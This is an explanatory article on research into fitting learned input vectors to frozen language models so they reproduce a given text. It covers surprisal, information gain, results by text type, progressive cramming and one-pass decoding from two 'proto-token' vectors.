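# Do language models reconstruct text from learned vectors by using language knowledge or low-level token patterns?

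## What is being reconstructed, and what would count as using language knowledge?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has 50,304 entries in Pythia, a family of open research models, and 128,256 in Meta's Llama 3. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each vocabulary entry comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again.

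The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers from a lookup table, because neural networks compute with numbers. These vectors are called input embeddings. According to *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026), they "define the meanings of tokens for computer processing". Each vector has 2,048 numbers in the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter version. Training sets the numbers in the table along with the model's other weights.

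The rest of the network will accept any vector of the right length, though, including vectors that correspond to no token. Researchers can therefore take a trained model, choose a text, and search for an input vector that makes the model output that text word for word. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, did this with one vector, from which the model generates the text token by token. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, used two vectors and had the model produce the whole text in a single pass. (The conference version's title has "Hidden" instead of "Latent".) Both searches succeed on texts hundreds of tokens long.

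The model's contribution is less clear. It might apply what it learned in training about grammar, facts and storytelling, so that the vector only has to supply the rest. Or it might do little more than decode the vector, using a code that has nothing to do with language.

### Fitting a vector to a text

The search starts from random numbers. The program places the vector at the model's input, runs the model and reads off the probability of each correct token of the target text. It then combines these probabilities into one number, the loss:

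$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid \text{input})$$

Here $t_1, \dots, t_N$ are the tokens of the target text. The input is the learned vector or vectors, plus the target text before position $i$ if the model generates text token by token. The loss is zero if the model gives every correct token a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall.

Next the program calculates, for each number in the vector, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. It adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and runs the model again. This is gradient descent, the same method used to train the model, but here it changes only the few thousand numbers in the vector. The model's weights stay fixed, so the model is called frozen. Kuratov and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 rounds per text and stopped early if every token came out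 right. Each text took from about a dozen seconds to 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

The method descends from prompt tuning, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) introduced in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* as an efficient way to adapt a frozen model to a task. They put a few vectors, called a "soft prompt", in front of the input and trained only those vectors by gradient descent. A soft prompt condenses many examples of a task into something like an instruction, whereas a vector in the reconstruction experiments has to make the model reproduce one particular text exactly.

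Each text needs its own search. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes a version of the procedure that adds one new vocabulary entry per text, and acknowledges that this amounts to overfitting the vector to a single sequence. Overfitting is usually a fault in machine learning because the result fails on new data, but here it is intended, since the vector only has to reproduce one text.

Because the model's weights were frozen before the search for the vector began, they can't record which text was chosen as the target. The learned vector has to hold the information that singles out that text. The weights can still supply whatever holds for text in general, and they may also hold parts of the target if it was in the training data. The experiments try to find out how much the reconstruction uses what the weights supply.

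### Surprisal

Answering that takes a measure of how much of a text the model could have predicted without help. The usual one is surprisal, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a token in its context:

$$s(t_i) = -\log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. A text's total surprisal, written $H_{LM}$ in the papers, is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens.

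The phrase "once upon a time" can serve as an example, with one token per word and invented but plausible probabilities. Thousands of other words could also open a text, so "once" might have a probability of 1/1,024, or 10 bits of surprisal. After "once", "upon" might have a probability of 1/4, or 2 bits. "A" at 0.97 and "time" at 0.94 add 0.04 and 0.09 bits, so the phrase totals about 12 bits, 10 of them from the first word. In "once gravel tenor invoice", the first word again contributes 10 bits, but each of the others might have a probability near 1/131,072, or 17 bits, for a total of 61. The second phrase has about five times the total surprisal of the first, though both are four tokens long.

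Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can use a model's next-token probabilities to compress a text into a file whose size in bits is almost exactly the text's total surprisal. Anyone with the same model can decompress the file. So $H_{LM}$ is roughly the amount of information that someone who has the model still needs to recover the text.

The figure always applies to one text under one model. Kuratov and colleagues warn against comparing absolute values between models with different vocabularies, since these split the same sentence into different tokens. The units may also differ between papers. Kuratov and colleagues and *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) report bits, but Mezentsev and Oseledets give the formula without stating the base of the logarithm. If they used natural logarithms, their totals would be about 31% smaller than in bits.

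Two further quantities recur in the experiments. Token capacity is the longest text that a model reconstructs with at least 99% of its tokens correct. Information gain is the amount by which a learned vector lowers the total surprisal of its text:

$$C_H = H_{LM} - H_{LM+\text{[mem]}}$$

where [mem] stands for the learned vector. If a passage has a total surprisal of 1,000 bits without the vector and 50 bits with it, the information gain is 950 bits. Token capacity gives the same credit for "time" after "once upon a" as for "invoice" after "tenor". Information gain gives almost none for the former, because the model would have predicted it anyway.

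### The four kinds of text

The experiments draw on four sources of text, which a conference poster by Mezentsev and Oseledets labels seen, unseen, generated and random.

The seen text comes from PG-19, a collection of Project Gutenberg books. PG-19 is part of the Pile, the dataset on which the Pythia models were trained. Kuratov and colleagues call its presence in the other models' training data "highly plausible", which is fair for a public collection of books but unconfirmed. If a model reconstructs passages by recalling them, it should do better on this text than on text it hasn't seen.

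To test the models on text they had not been trained on, Kuratov and colleagues downloaded 21 stories from AO3, a fan fiction archive. Each story is over 20,000 words long and was published after October 2024, by which time every model in the study had finished training. The stories belong to fandoms such as Harry Potter and Star Wars, so their names and settings will appear in the training data of any model trained on the web. The comparison with PG-19 therefore isolates the effect of remembering particular passages, but not the effect of general knowledge, which helps with both sets of texts.

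Mezentsev and Oseledets also used text generated by the models themselves. They gave each model passages from PG-19 and had it write a continuation of the same length as each passage, sampling at temperature 1, which means each token is picked with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. They wanted text that fits the model's predictions by construction, without the habits that make a human author hard to predict. Such text should have a lower total surprisal than a novel, but perhaps not by much, because sampling at temperature 1 includes improbable tokens as often as the model's probabilities dictate. $H_{LM}$ is also computed from the continuation alone, so the opening words count as more surprising than they were when the model generated them with the book passage as context.

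Random-word text consists of words picked at random from the 100,000 most common in the vocabulary of GloVe, an older set of word vectors. It has no grammar, topic or plot. If every word on the list is equally likely, no predictor can average less than $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits per word.

That floor applies to words, but models work in tokens. Many of the 100,000 words are rare enough to split into several tokens, and once the first token is known, the rest can be easy to guess. Kuratov and colleagues list as a limitation that text drawn directly from the model's token vocabulary would be harder to predict, so random words may slightly overstate how much a vector can hold.

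Random-word text differs from a novel in its word frequencies as well as its lack of grammar. Drawing words uniformly from a long list makes rare words as common as "the", whereas in real prose a small set of short words makes up much of the text. Shuffling the words of a passage from a real book would change their order but keep their frequencies, so it would be a cleaner control for testing the effect of grammar specifically.

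### Three hypotheses

Direct storage is the hypothesis that gives language knowledge the smallest role. The vector would in effect be a list of the tokens' vocabulary numbers, which the frozen model only unpacks. Mezentsev and Oseledets describe this as the worst case, a vector "containing token_ids", because all the work of producing the text would then have happened during the search for the vector. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, every token takes the same $\log_2 128{,}256 \approx 17$ bits to identify.

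A second possibility is that the reconstruction exploits low-level patterns. Mezentsev and Oseledets use the phrase "low-level token patterns" without defining it, but likely candidates are the frequency of individual tokens, repetition within a passage, and pairs of words that are often adjacent, such as "of the". A code that uses these patterns can use fewer bits for common tokens than for rare ones. It needs no information about syntax beyond the neighbouring word, about who is speaking, or about what happened a paragraph earlier.

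According to the language knowledge hypothesis, the model uses its full predictive ability, and the vector supplies only what the model cannot predict. After "once upon a", for example, the vector needs to store almost nothing about "time".

The three explanations differ in which predictor determines how many bits a token takes up in the vector. Under direct storage, the predictor treats all tokens as equally likely, so every token takes the same number of bits. Under low-level patterns, the predictor is a crude statistical model. Under language knowledge, it is the language model itself, so a token takes as many bits as its surprisal. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a vector has room for 1,000 bits whatever the text, and the average surprisal per token is 4 bits for a novel, 3 for the model's own text and 8 for random words. Suppose also that the crude predictor needs 10 bits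 per token for the novel or the model's own text and 12.5 for random words. Each table cell lists the results for the novel, the model's own text and random words, in that order.

| Hypothesis | Price per token (bits) | Tokens that fit | Total surprisal of the text that fits (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct storage | 17 / 17 / 17 | 59 / 59 / 59 | 236 / 177 / 472 |
| Low-level patterns | 10 / 10 / 12.5 | 100 / 100 / 80 | 400 / 300 / 640 |
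| Language knowledge | 4 / 3 / 8 | 250 / 333 / 125 | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 |

If a model stores tokens directly, the number of tokens a vector can hold is the same for every kind of text, and their total surprisal is higher when the text is more surprising. If the model uses language knowledge, total surprisal at capacity is constant and the number of tokens varies. If it uses low-level patterns, the vector holds fewer tokens of random words than of prose, but the random words have more total surprisal.

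A lower token capacity on random words is evidence against pure direct storage, but it does little to separate the other two hypotheses, because both predict it. The size of the drop from ordinary text to random words is more informative, as is the total surprisal in each case.

In a side analysis, Kuratov and colleagues compressed the same kinds of text with standard methods, which gives some idea of how large a difference to expect between book text and random words. Huffman coding, which uses only symbol frequencies, shrank book text from PG-19 by a factor of 1.81 and random words by 1.77. The program zlib, which also uses repeated strings, shrank them by 2.28 and 1.80. Arithmetic coding with probabilities from Pythia-160M, the smallest Pythia model in the study, reached 6.77 and 2.83. A file of fixed size therefore holds about 2% more book text than random words with Huffman coding, 27%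 more with zlib, and 2.4 times as much with Pythia-160M.

These ratios are rough guides. They count characters, and random words probably use more tokens per character than prose does, so the ratios would be smaller if counted in tokens. zlib also starts each file with no information about English, whereas a trained network would already have token frequencies and common word pairs, so a low-level mechanism inside a language model could well outperform zlib. Still, an advantage for prose of only a few per cent would be unlikely if the model were making full use of its language knowledge, and frequencies alone would be unlikely to produce an advantage of two or three times.

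The model's own text can also be compared with a novel. If reconstruction relies on low-level patterns, the token capacity should be about the same for both, since text sampled from a good model has nearly the same word frequencies and common pairs as a novel. If it relies on language knowledge, the capacity should be higher for the model's own text, but only in proportion to the difference in surprisal. In the table, that difference is a quarter, and the capacity rises by a third. If the model's own text were only 5% less surprising to it than a novel, the capacity should rise by about 5%. An experiment that tests only a few widely spaced text lengths would miss that increase, so finding equal capacities would be very weak evidence for or against either hypothesis.

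The comparison between seen and unseen text works in the same way. A passage that the model has memorised has low surprisal, so if reconstruction uses language knowledge, in the broad sense that includes memory of the passage, more of it should fit in the vector. Direct storage predicts no difference. Low-level patterns also predict none, provided the two sources are similar in vocabulary and style. If the model has memorised little of the PG-19 passages, which is quite possible for a few pages out of a huge training set, all three hypotheses predict much the same result.

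All of this assumes that a vector has the same usable capacity for every text, which experiments need to check. Kuratov and colleagues calculate that 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each hold 32,768 bits, in principle enough to list about 1,931 tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary without any help from language. A long reconstruction is therefore not in itself a sign of language knowledge. But gradient descent has to find values for those numbers that the frozen network can decode, and it may stop well short of the best ones. Mezentsev and Oseledets say that their limit of 5,000 rounds was often too low for the search to converge. If the search is slower on random words for reasons unrelated to their information content, the result would look like a difference in how much the vector can store.

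The hypotheses are not mutually exclusive, and Mezentsev and Oseledets note that intermediate cases are possible. A vector could spell out the opening words fairly directly and leave later ones to the model's predictions, or the information needed to encode a token could lie anywhere between the crude predictor's figure and the language model's. The mix could also differ between the two experiments. When the model writes token by token, it can predict each token from the text so far, as usual. In a single pass it has only the learned vectors, so any language knowledge it applies has to work without the preceding words.

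## How much text can one vector hold when the model writes token by token?

Kuratov and colleagues put the learned vector, which they call a memory vector, before the text's first token. During the search, the frozen model predicts the first token from the memory vector alone, the second from the memory vector and the true first token, and so on.

Researchers call this way of scoring teacher forcing because the model always gets the true preceding text instead of its own predictions. A wrong prediction at token 10 therefore doesn't affect the prediction at token 11, whereas in free generation the model has to continue from its own mistake.

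Kuratov and colleagues also used teacher forcing to measure accuracy, so the 99% threshold for token capacity is the share of tokens the model's top prediction gets right given the true preceding text. For natural text, they tried 16 lengths between 64 and 3,072 tokens, with 50 passages at each length. The next length they tried after 1,568 tokens was 2,048, so a capacity of 1,568 means the true limit is somewhere between the two. The threshold is also stricter for short passages, because an 80-token passage fails with one wrong token, while a 1,568-token passage can have 15 and still pass.

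Token capacity includes tokens that the model would have predicted correctly anyway. Token gain leaves them out:

$$C_{\text{tokens}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(t_i = \hat{t}_i^{\,\text{[mem]}}\big) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(t_i = \hat{t}_i\big)$$

The first sum counts correct top predictions with the memory vector, and the second counts them without it. If a model predicts 30 of 100 tokens correctly without the vector and 99 with it, the token gain is 69. Information gain makes the same comparison in bits, so it also captures improvements that don't change the top prediction. If the vector raises the probability of the correct token from 1/1,000 to 1/4, information gain rises by about 8 bits, even if another token is still more probable and the token gain is zero.

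### The theoretical ceiling

The ceiling of about 1,931 tokens for Llama-3.2-1B comes from a general formula that Kuratov and colleagues give for a vector of $d$ numbers with $b$ bits each and a vocabulary of size $|V|$:

$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|}$$

Llama-3.1-8B has vectors twice as long, so its ceiling is about 3,862.

This is a true upper limit only if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. A code that used the model's predictions could store more tokens. At 3 bits per token, the 32,768 bits in a Llama-3.2-1B vector would be enough for almost 11,000 tokens.

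No model came close even to the lower figure. Kuratov and colleagues report on a conference poster that models use 10–30% of the ceiling, calculated as token gain divided by the ceiling. Llama-3.1-8B reaches 28% on books, and Pythia-1.4B about 8%. The share is smaller when measured in bits, since Llama-3.1-8B's information gain of 4,866 bits is about 7% of the 65,536 bits in its vector. Kuratov and colleagues also report a compression ratio of about 0.8, meaning the vector takes up more disk space than the text it reproduces.

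Some of a vector's capacity goes unused because many different vectors can encode the same text, which an efficient code would avoid. When Kuratov and colleagues fitted vectors to the same 64-token passage from different random starting points, they got very different vectors that all reproduced it.

### Results by type of text

The table gives the main results from Kuratov and colleagues. Each cell lists the figures for PG-19 books, fan fiction and random words, in that order.

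| Model | Token capacity | Token gain | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 / 80 / 65 | 71 / 71 / 61 | 396 / 378 / 501 |
| Pythia-410M | 96 / 96 / 72 | 81 / 81 / 77 | 431 / 430 / 630 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 / 192 / 139 | 158 / 153 / 144 | 793 / 777 / 1,108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 / 512 / 316 | 426 / 450 / 295 | 2,120 / 2,214 / 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 / 1,024 / 460 | 720 / 734 / 457 | 3,292 / 3,355 / 3,383 |
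| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 / 1,568 / 792 | 1,094 / 1,072 / 623 | 4,866 / 4,769 / 4,541 |

Books from PG-19 and unseen fan fiction give nearly the same results. Information gains differ by less than 5% in every model, and token capacity differs only for Pythia-1.4B, where it is one tested length higher on fan fiction. PG-19 was in Pythia's training data, so recall of memorised passages doesn't seem to contribute much.

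In all six models, one vector holds fewer tokens of random words than of natural text. In Llama-3.1-8B, capacity falls by about half, from 1,568 tokens to 792. Because of the gaps between tested lengths, the true ratio of natural-text capacity to random-word capacity could be from 2.0 to 2.6. In Pythia-1.4B, capacity is only 15% to 38% higher for natural text.

By contrast, information gain in the three Llama 3 models is about the same for random words as for books, to within 7%. OLMo-1B and Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B follow the same pattern. In the other nine of the 14 models in Kuratov and colleagues' full results, information gain is 26% to 50% higher on random words. These nine are four sizes of Pythia, OPT-1.3B and four sizes of Mamba, which has a different architecture from the rest. Kuratov and colleagues name only Pythia as the exception.

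Kuratov and colleagues also plotted the total surprisal of each passage with and without its memory vector, for lengths from 8 tokens upwards. The plots amount to a simple rule:

$$H_{LM+\text{[mem]}} \approx \max(0,\; H_{LM} - C_H)$$

The vector removes a roughly fixed number of bits of uncertainty from the model's predictions, and the model reproduces the whole passage if it contains fewer bits than that. With Llama-3.1-8B, a 4,000-bit passage fits completely. A 6,000-bit passage would have about 1,100 bits left over, so some predictions would be wrong or uncertain. The vector removes about as many bits from passages of random words as from passages of books.

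The reported gains appear to come from passages too long to fit in one vector. OLMo-1B, for example, has a token gain of 406 on books but a token capacity of 384, which would be impossible if both came from the same passages. Subtracting token gain from token capacity therefore only roughly estimates how many tokens a model predicts without the vector.

Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With 32 memory vectors, Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens, which together with the vectors fill its 2,048-token input. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector, a little below the 512 it reproduced from one. Kuratov and colleagues extrapolate that Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce *The Hobbit*, which is about 120,000 tokens long, from 128 vectors, but they did not test this.

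### Errors at the first two tokens

A model can score 99% under teacher forcing and still get almost every token wrong when it writes the text by itself. Tarasov and colleagues took vectors that scored about 99% and let the models generate freely, choosing the most probable token each time. On passages of 1,568 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B got an average of 0.4% of the tokens right.

The few errors came at the start, where they affected everything after them. Llama-3.1-8B got the first two tokens wrong in all 50 passages. It was then continuing a different text, and the vector could not return it to the original passage because the vector had been fitted on the assumption that the preceding text was correct.

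A likely reason is that the loss gives every token the same weight. Two bad predictions out of 1,568 barely raise the loss, and the model has almost no preceding text to use at the start. Tarasov and colleagues tried tripling the weight of the first two tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, this corrected the first token in every passage, but the second was still always wrong, and free generation stayed below 1%.

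Tarasov and colleagues give three different figures for how well free generation works with the older method on Llama-3.1-8B and 1,568-token passages: 0.4%, 1.3% and 40.4%. They don't explain the discrepancy, but it probably comes from differences in teacher-forced accuracy, which was 99.07%, 99.72% and 99.96% respectively, or about 15, 4 and 0.6 wrong tokens per passage. With an average of 0.6 errors, many passages would have none, and the model could write those out in full. The 40.4% figure has a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, as you would expect if most passages came out either almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong.

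So the older method can yield exact text if the search continues until no errors remain. The 99% threshold doesn't require exact text, and the capacities in the table above are best read as teacher-forced results.

### Progressive cramming

Tarasov and colleagues measure exact reconstruction by lengthening the target one token at a time, a method they call progressive cramming. The search first finds a vector that makes the model predict the first token. It then adds the second token to the target and continues from that vector until the model predicts both tokens correctly. The search keeps adding tokens until it fails to fit a new one within 1,000 rounds or reaches 10,000 rounds in total. The result for each passage is the longest opening stretch that the model predicts without errors.

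On this stricter test, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1,438 tokens, with a standard deviation of 380 across passages. This is 8% below the 1,568 tokens that Kuratov and colleagues reported, so their figure holds up fairly well.

The paper's main comparison lists 100% accuracy for progressive cramming in free generation, but an appendix gives the actual figures as 68.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 70.5% for Pythia-1.4B. In principle, free generation should be fully accurate if every prediction is right given the true preceding text, because the model should write the first token correctly, then the second, and so on to the end.

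The cause is rounding. The search stops as soon as the correct token scores even slightly higher than the runner-up, so many predictions are near-ties. Under teacher forcing, the model processes the full passage at once, while in free generation its input grows one token at a time. The software for attention, the step in which each position draws on earlier ones, splits the input into blocks and adds up the results in an order that depends on the input's length. Computers round as they add, so a different order can change the last digits of a score and reverse a near-tie. If that happens early in the passage, the model fails to reproduce the rest.

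Tarasov and colleagues checked this by regenerating the text with an input of constant length, which recovered most of the lost tokens, while higher numerical precision did not. They consider consistent processing the better remedy because it does not reduce capacity.

The alternative is to keep searching until the correct token leads by a set margin. With a margin of 2 in the model's raw scores (before they are converted to probabilities), accuracy in free generation rose to 97% for Llama-3.1-8B, at an average of 1,251 tokens. Reaching 100% also required changing the loss to give more weight to tokens that still lacked the margin, and capacity then fell to 700 tokens with a margin of 1. One vector can reliably make an 8-billion-parameter model write out hundreds of tokens, but whether it can reach 1,568 depends on the decoding software.

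### How far the search limits the result

The capacities also depend on how well the search works. The learning rate sets how far the vector moves in each round. Kuratov and colleagues used a rate of 0.01 for all models, while Tarasov and colleagues varied it, using progressive cramming on ten passages. For Pythia-1.4B, raising the rate from 0.01 to 0.5 increased capacity from 188 to 544 tokens and information gain from 581 to 1,694 bits. For Llama-3.1-8B, a rate of 1.0 gave almost the same capacity as 0.01.

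For other models, it helped to have the search adjust a shorter list of numbers and a matrix that converts that list into the vector, instead of adjusting the vector directly. For SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, this raised capacity from 335 tokens to 957 and information gain from 1,208 bits to 3,271. The result is still a single vector of 2,048 numbers, read by the same frozen model, so vectors that could hold 957 tokens already existed and the simpler search had failed to find them.

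This weakens the evidence from Pythia. Kuratov and colleagues measured 793 bits for Pythia-1.4B on books, less than half of what Tarasov and colleagues later got from the same model, so it is not the vector's limit. Kuratov and colleagues' higher figure for random words, 1,108 bits, is also below the later result for books. The search may have progressed faster on random words, where each token has more surprisal to remove. The same could be true of OPT and Mamba. Tarasov and colleagues measured capacity on books and fan fiction but not on random words, so we can't tell from their results whether a better search would remove the exception.

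*Memory Tokens*, the study by Sastre and Rosá that adds one vocabulary entry per text, tests a wider range of texts and gives another example of the search's influence. It used 20 passages from each of three sets: short extracts from an English blog post about language models, long extracts from the same post, and extracts from a Spanish university website, some with names and video links. The search ran for at most 3,000 rounds. The table shows how many of the 20 passages each model reconstructed without error.

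| Model | English, about 23 tokens | English, about 213 tokens | Spanish, about 237 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Llama-3.1-8B also reproduced Spanish tweets containing hurtful language, so the method isn't confined to English or to fiction. But these results can't show whether one kind of text is easier than another, because the model scored perfectly on every set and the passages are far shorter than its capacity.

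The smaller models did much worse than the results of Kuratov and colleagues would suggest. Llama-3.2-1B reconstructed only one of the 20 long English passages, though its capacity is supposedly 512 tokens. The requirement of a perfect match can't fully explain this, because the model's average accuracy on these passages was only 60%. The search used an average of 2,988 of its 3,000 rounds, so it almost always ran out of rounds. Its learning rates, between 0.2 and 1.0, were also much higher than those Kuratov and colleagues used, and may not have suited the model.

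### The role of the model's own predictions

Kuratov and colleagues see the vector as an episodic memory that stores the details of one particular text. They conclude that its capacity is "language agnostic", meaning it doesn't depend on what the model knows about language. The Llama 3 results support this, at least for the vector, because information gain is about the same whether the text is a novel, a new piece of fan fiction or a list of random words.

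However, these bits measure surprisal, which depends on the model's predictions. For Llama-3.1-8B, dividing information gain by token capacity gives roughly 3.1 bits per token for books and 5.7 for random words. The vector provides about the same number of bits in both cases, but they cover almost twice as many tokens in books because the model can predict much of a novel by itself. If the vector stored tokens directly, token capacity would be the same for both. The vector's capacity in bits can therefore be independent of language knowledge even though the length of the reconstructed text depends heavily on it.

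It is unsurprising that language knowledge plays some role, given the design of the experiment. The model always predicts the next token from the preceding text, just as it would without a memory vector. The vector only has to change the predictions that would otherwise be wrong. Even a crude list of corrections, such as "at position 7, write 'gravel'", would cover a longer passage of a novel than of random words, because the novel needs fewer corrections.

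Token gain counts the corrections, so it can test the idea of a crude list. If each correction took up the same space, token gain would be equal for books and random words. It nearly is in Pythia-1.4B (158 and 144) and OPT-1.3B (132 and 129). But in Llama-3.1-8B, the vector supplies 1,094 corrections for books and only 623 for random words. Each correction to a book must take up less space in that model, perhaps because the right word is often already among its top few candidates. The newer model seems to use its predictions more fully than a list of corrections would require, although the doubts about the search for Pythia apply here too.

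Tarasov and colleagues let SmolLM2-1.7B see between 128 and 1,024 tokens of the book leading up to the target passage, so the vector had to store only the passage itself. Capacity was between 353 and 364 tokens, compared with 335 without earlier text, and information gain barely changed. They take this to mean that capacity depends on the passage and not on the text around it. But the language knowledge hypothesis would also predict a small increase, because earlier pages help most with the first few sentences of a passage, and after that the passage provides most of its own context.

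## How can two vectors yield a whole text in a single pass?

Mezentsev and Oseledets took away the preceding words that the model relies on in token-by-token reconstruction. Their input consists only of two learned vectors, which they call proto-tokens. The vector e appears once, at the start, and copies of the vector m fill the remaining positions. For a text of N tokens, the input is

$$Z = [e, \underbrace{m, m, \dots, m}_{N-1}]$$

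The model processes all N positions together, and its top prediction at each position becomes the token at that place in the text. The search adjusts e and m to minimise the same loss as before, but with only the proto-tokens as input:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid e, \underbrace{m, \dots, m}_{i-1})$$

The target text appears in this formula only as the list of correct answers.

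### A four-token example

For "once upon a time", again with one token per word, the input is e, m, m, m. The model uses causal attention, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The table compares the input available at each position with what would be available in token-by-token reconstruction.

| Position | Correct token | Available in one pass | Available token by token |
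|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | once | e | [mem] |
| 2 | upon | e, m | [mem], once |
| 3 | a | e, m, m | [mem], once, upon |
| 4 | time | e, m, m, m | [mem], once, upon, a |

A language model can easily predict "time" when the input contains "once upon a". But when it generates the whole text in a single pass, no position has access to any of the preceding words, so ordinary next-token prediction has no text to work from.

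Language knowledge could still help through the model's internal states. A language model is a stack of layers (16 in Llama-3.2-1B), and each layer computes a new vector for every position from the vectors in the layer below. Partway up, the vector at position 3 might already represent "a", and position 4 could use it in the next layer. The model might then favour "time" for the usual reason, even though "a" was never in the input.

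But each such step uses a layer, so if every word depended on the one before it, the chain could be only about 16 words long, and Llama-3.2-1B reconstructs hundreds of tokens. The model could run many short chains side by side, but it can't build a passage word by word as it does in ordinary generation.

One advantage of predicting each token without the preceding text is that errors don't spread. A wrong second token ruined free generation from a memory vector, but here it doesn't affect the other tokens. An accuracy of 99% therefore means that 99% of the tokens in the model's own output are correct.

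### How identical inputs produce different words

Positions 2, 3 and 4 all receive the vector m but have to produce different tokens, which attention makes possible. Each layer has several attention heads, and at each position a head computes a weighted average of vectors called values, one from each available position. Llama models use rotary position encoding, in which the distance between two positions affects the weights but not the values.

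In the first layer, all copies of m have the same value. From the definition of rotary attention in Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, it follows that a head's output at position i is

$$o_i = w_i\, v_e + (1 - w_i)\, v_m$$

where $v_e$ and $v_m$ are the values computed from e and m, and $w_i$ is the share of attention that goes to e. Only $w_i$ changes from one position to the next. If a head weighted all available positions equally, $w_i$ would be 1/2 at position 2, 1/3 at position 3 and 1/4 at position 4. Other heads weight distance differently, so together their shares can identify a position. From the second layer on, the positions no longer hold identical vectors, and the rest of the network can turn the differences into different tokens.

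The same reasoning shows why one vector isn't enough. If every position holds the same vector, a weighted average of the values is the same whatever the weights are. Gu and colleagues prove that the internal states then stay identical at every position in every layer, so the model makes the same prediction at every position.

### The arrangement test

Mezentsev and Oseledets tested several arrangements of the vectors with Llama-3.2-1B on the openings of 50 PG-19 texts. The table shows how each arrangement would look for a four-token text, and the average share of tokens reconstructed correctly at three lengths.

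| Arrangement | 2 tokens | 4 tokens | 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| e e e e | 45% | 17% | 1% |
| e e m m | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| e m e m | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| e m m m m | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| e m m m | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The results for the single repeated vector are close to what the proof implies. In a text of two different tokens, repeating one prediction can get at most half of them right, and in a text of four different tokens the maximum is 25%. At 256 tokens, the search scored lower than it could have. Predicting the passage's most common token everywhere, perhaps a comma or "the", would probably have scored a few per cent.

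The arrangement e e m m also does worse than the proof requires. The first two positions must give the same prediction, but positions 3 and 4 have different inputs available, so the model could get three of four tokens right. It averaged about half a correct token. Either the search failed to find good vectors, or two copies of e at the start interfere with decoding in some other way.

Alternating the vectors works for short texts but mostly fails at 256 tokens, probably because e then appears at many distances from each position, so its distance no longer identifies the position clearly. The average was 17%, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, so a few passages probably did much better.

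The two best arrangements differ only in length. With N copies of m after e, there is one more position than tokens, so the model's prediction at e goes unused. With N−1 copies, the model has to predict the first token from e alone. The paper's caption swaps these descriptions, but only this reading fits the number of positions and the loss formula. Scores vary too much between passages for the difference between 97% and 99% to show that the shorter version is better.

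### The search and its starting point

The search starts by drawing every number in e and m from a standard normal distribution. It uses AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number and pulls the numbers slightly towards zero. Mezentsev and Oseledets set both the learning rate and the strength of this pull to 0.01. They set both of AdamW's averaging constants to 0.9, so recent rounds dominate its estimate of which way to move.

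Since m appears in N−1 places, changing it affects all of them. An adjustment that corrects token 50 may make token 51 wrong, so the search has to find one vector that works at every position.

For Llama-3.2-1B, the search took an average of 27 seconds for 128 tokens and 87 seconds for 256. Its maximum of 5,000 rounds was often too low, so Mezentsev and Oseledets report the best results across passages and present them as evidence that one-pass decoding is possible, not as a precise limit. Once the vectors are ready, one-pass reconstruction is about 279 times as fast on average as token-by-token reconstruction, because the model runs once instead of once per token.

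The outcome also depends on the random starting values. When Mezentsev and Oseledets ran the search ten times on each of 256 book passages, accuracy at 256 tokens averaged 98% across all runs and 100% when they took the best run for each passage. Restarts matter much more when texts share a vector.

### The sharing test

Because having two vectors matters so much, Mezentsev and Oseledets suspected that one of them might be purely structural and hold nothing about the particular text, in which case many texts could share it. To test this, they divided the 256 passages into groups of 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256. All passages in a group had to share either e or m, while each kept its own version of the other vector.

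| Shared vector | Accuracy | Groups of 1 | Groups of 16 | Group of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | average run | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| e | best of ten runs | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| m | average run | 98% | 86% | 83% |
| m | best of ten runs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All 256 texts can share either vector, m or e, if the search gets enough restarts. The other vector then has to contain everything that distinguishes one text from another, so neither vector is inherently the one that stores the text.

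In the main arrangement, the model predicts the first token from e alone, so all texts that share e must get the same first token. If they begin differently, they can't all be reconstructed exactly, although one error in 256 tokens still leaves an accuracy of 99.6%.

The best-of-ten figures also make sharing look easier than it is. They use the best run for each passage, and those runs may have had different shared vectors. In an average run, a single m shared by all the passages gave 83%. The published averages don't show that any one m works almost perfectly for all 256 passages, although Mezentsev and Oseledets call m "universal" on their conference poster.

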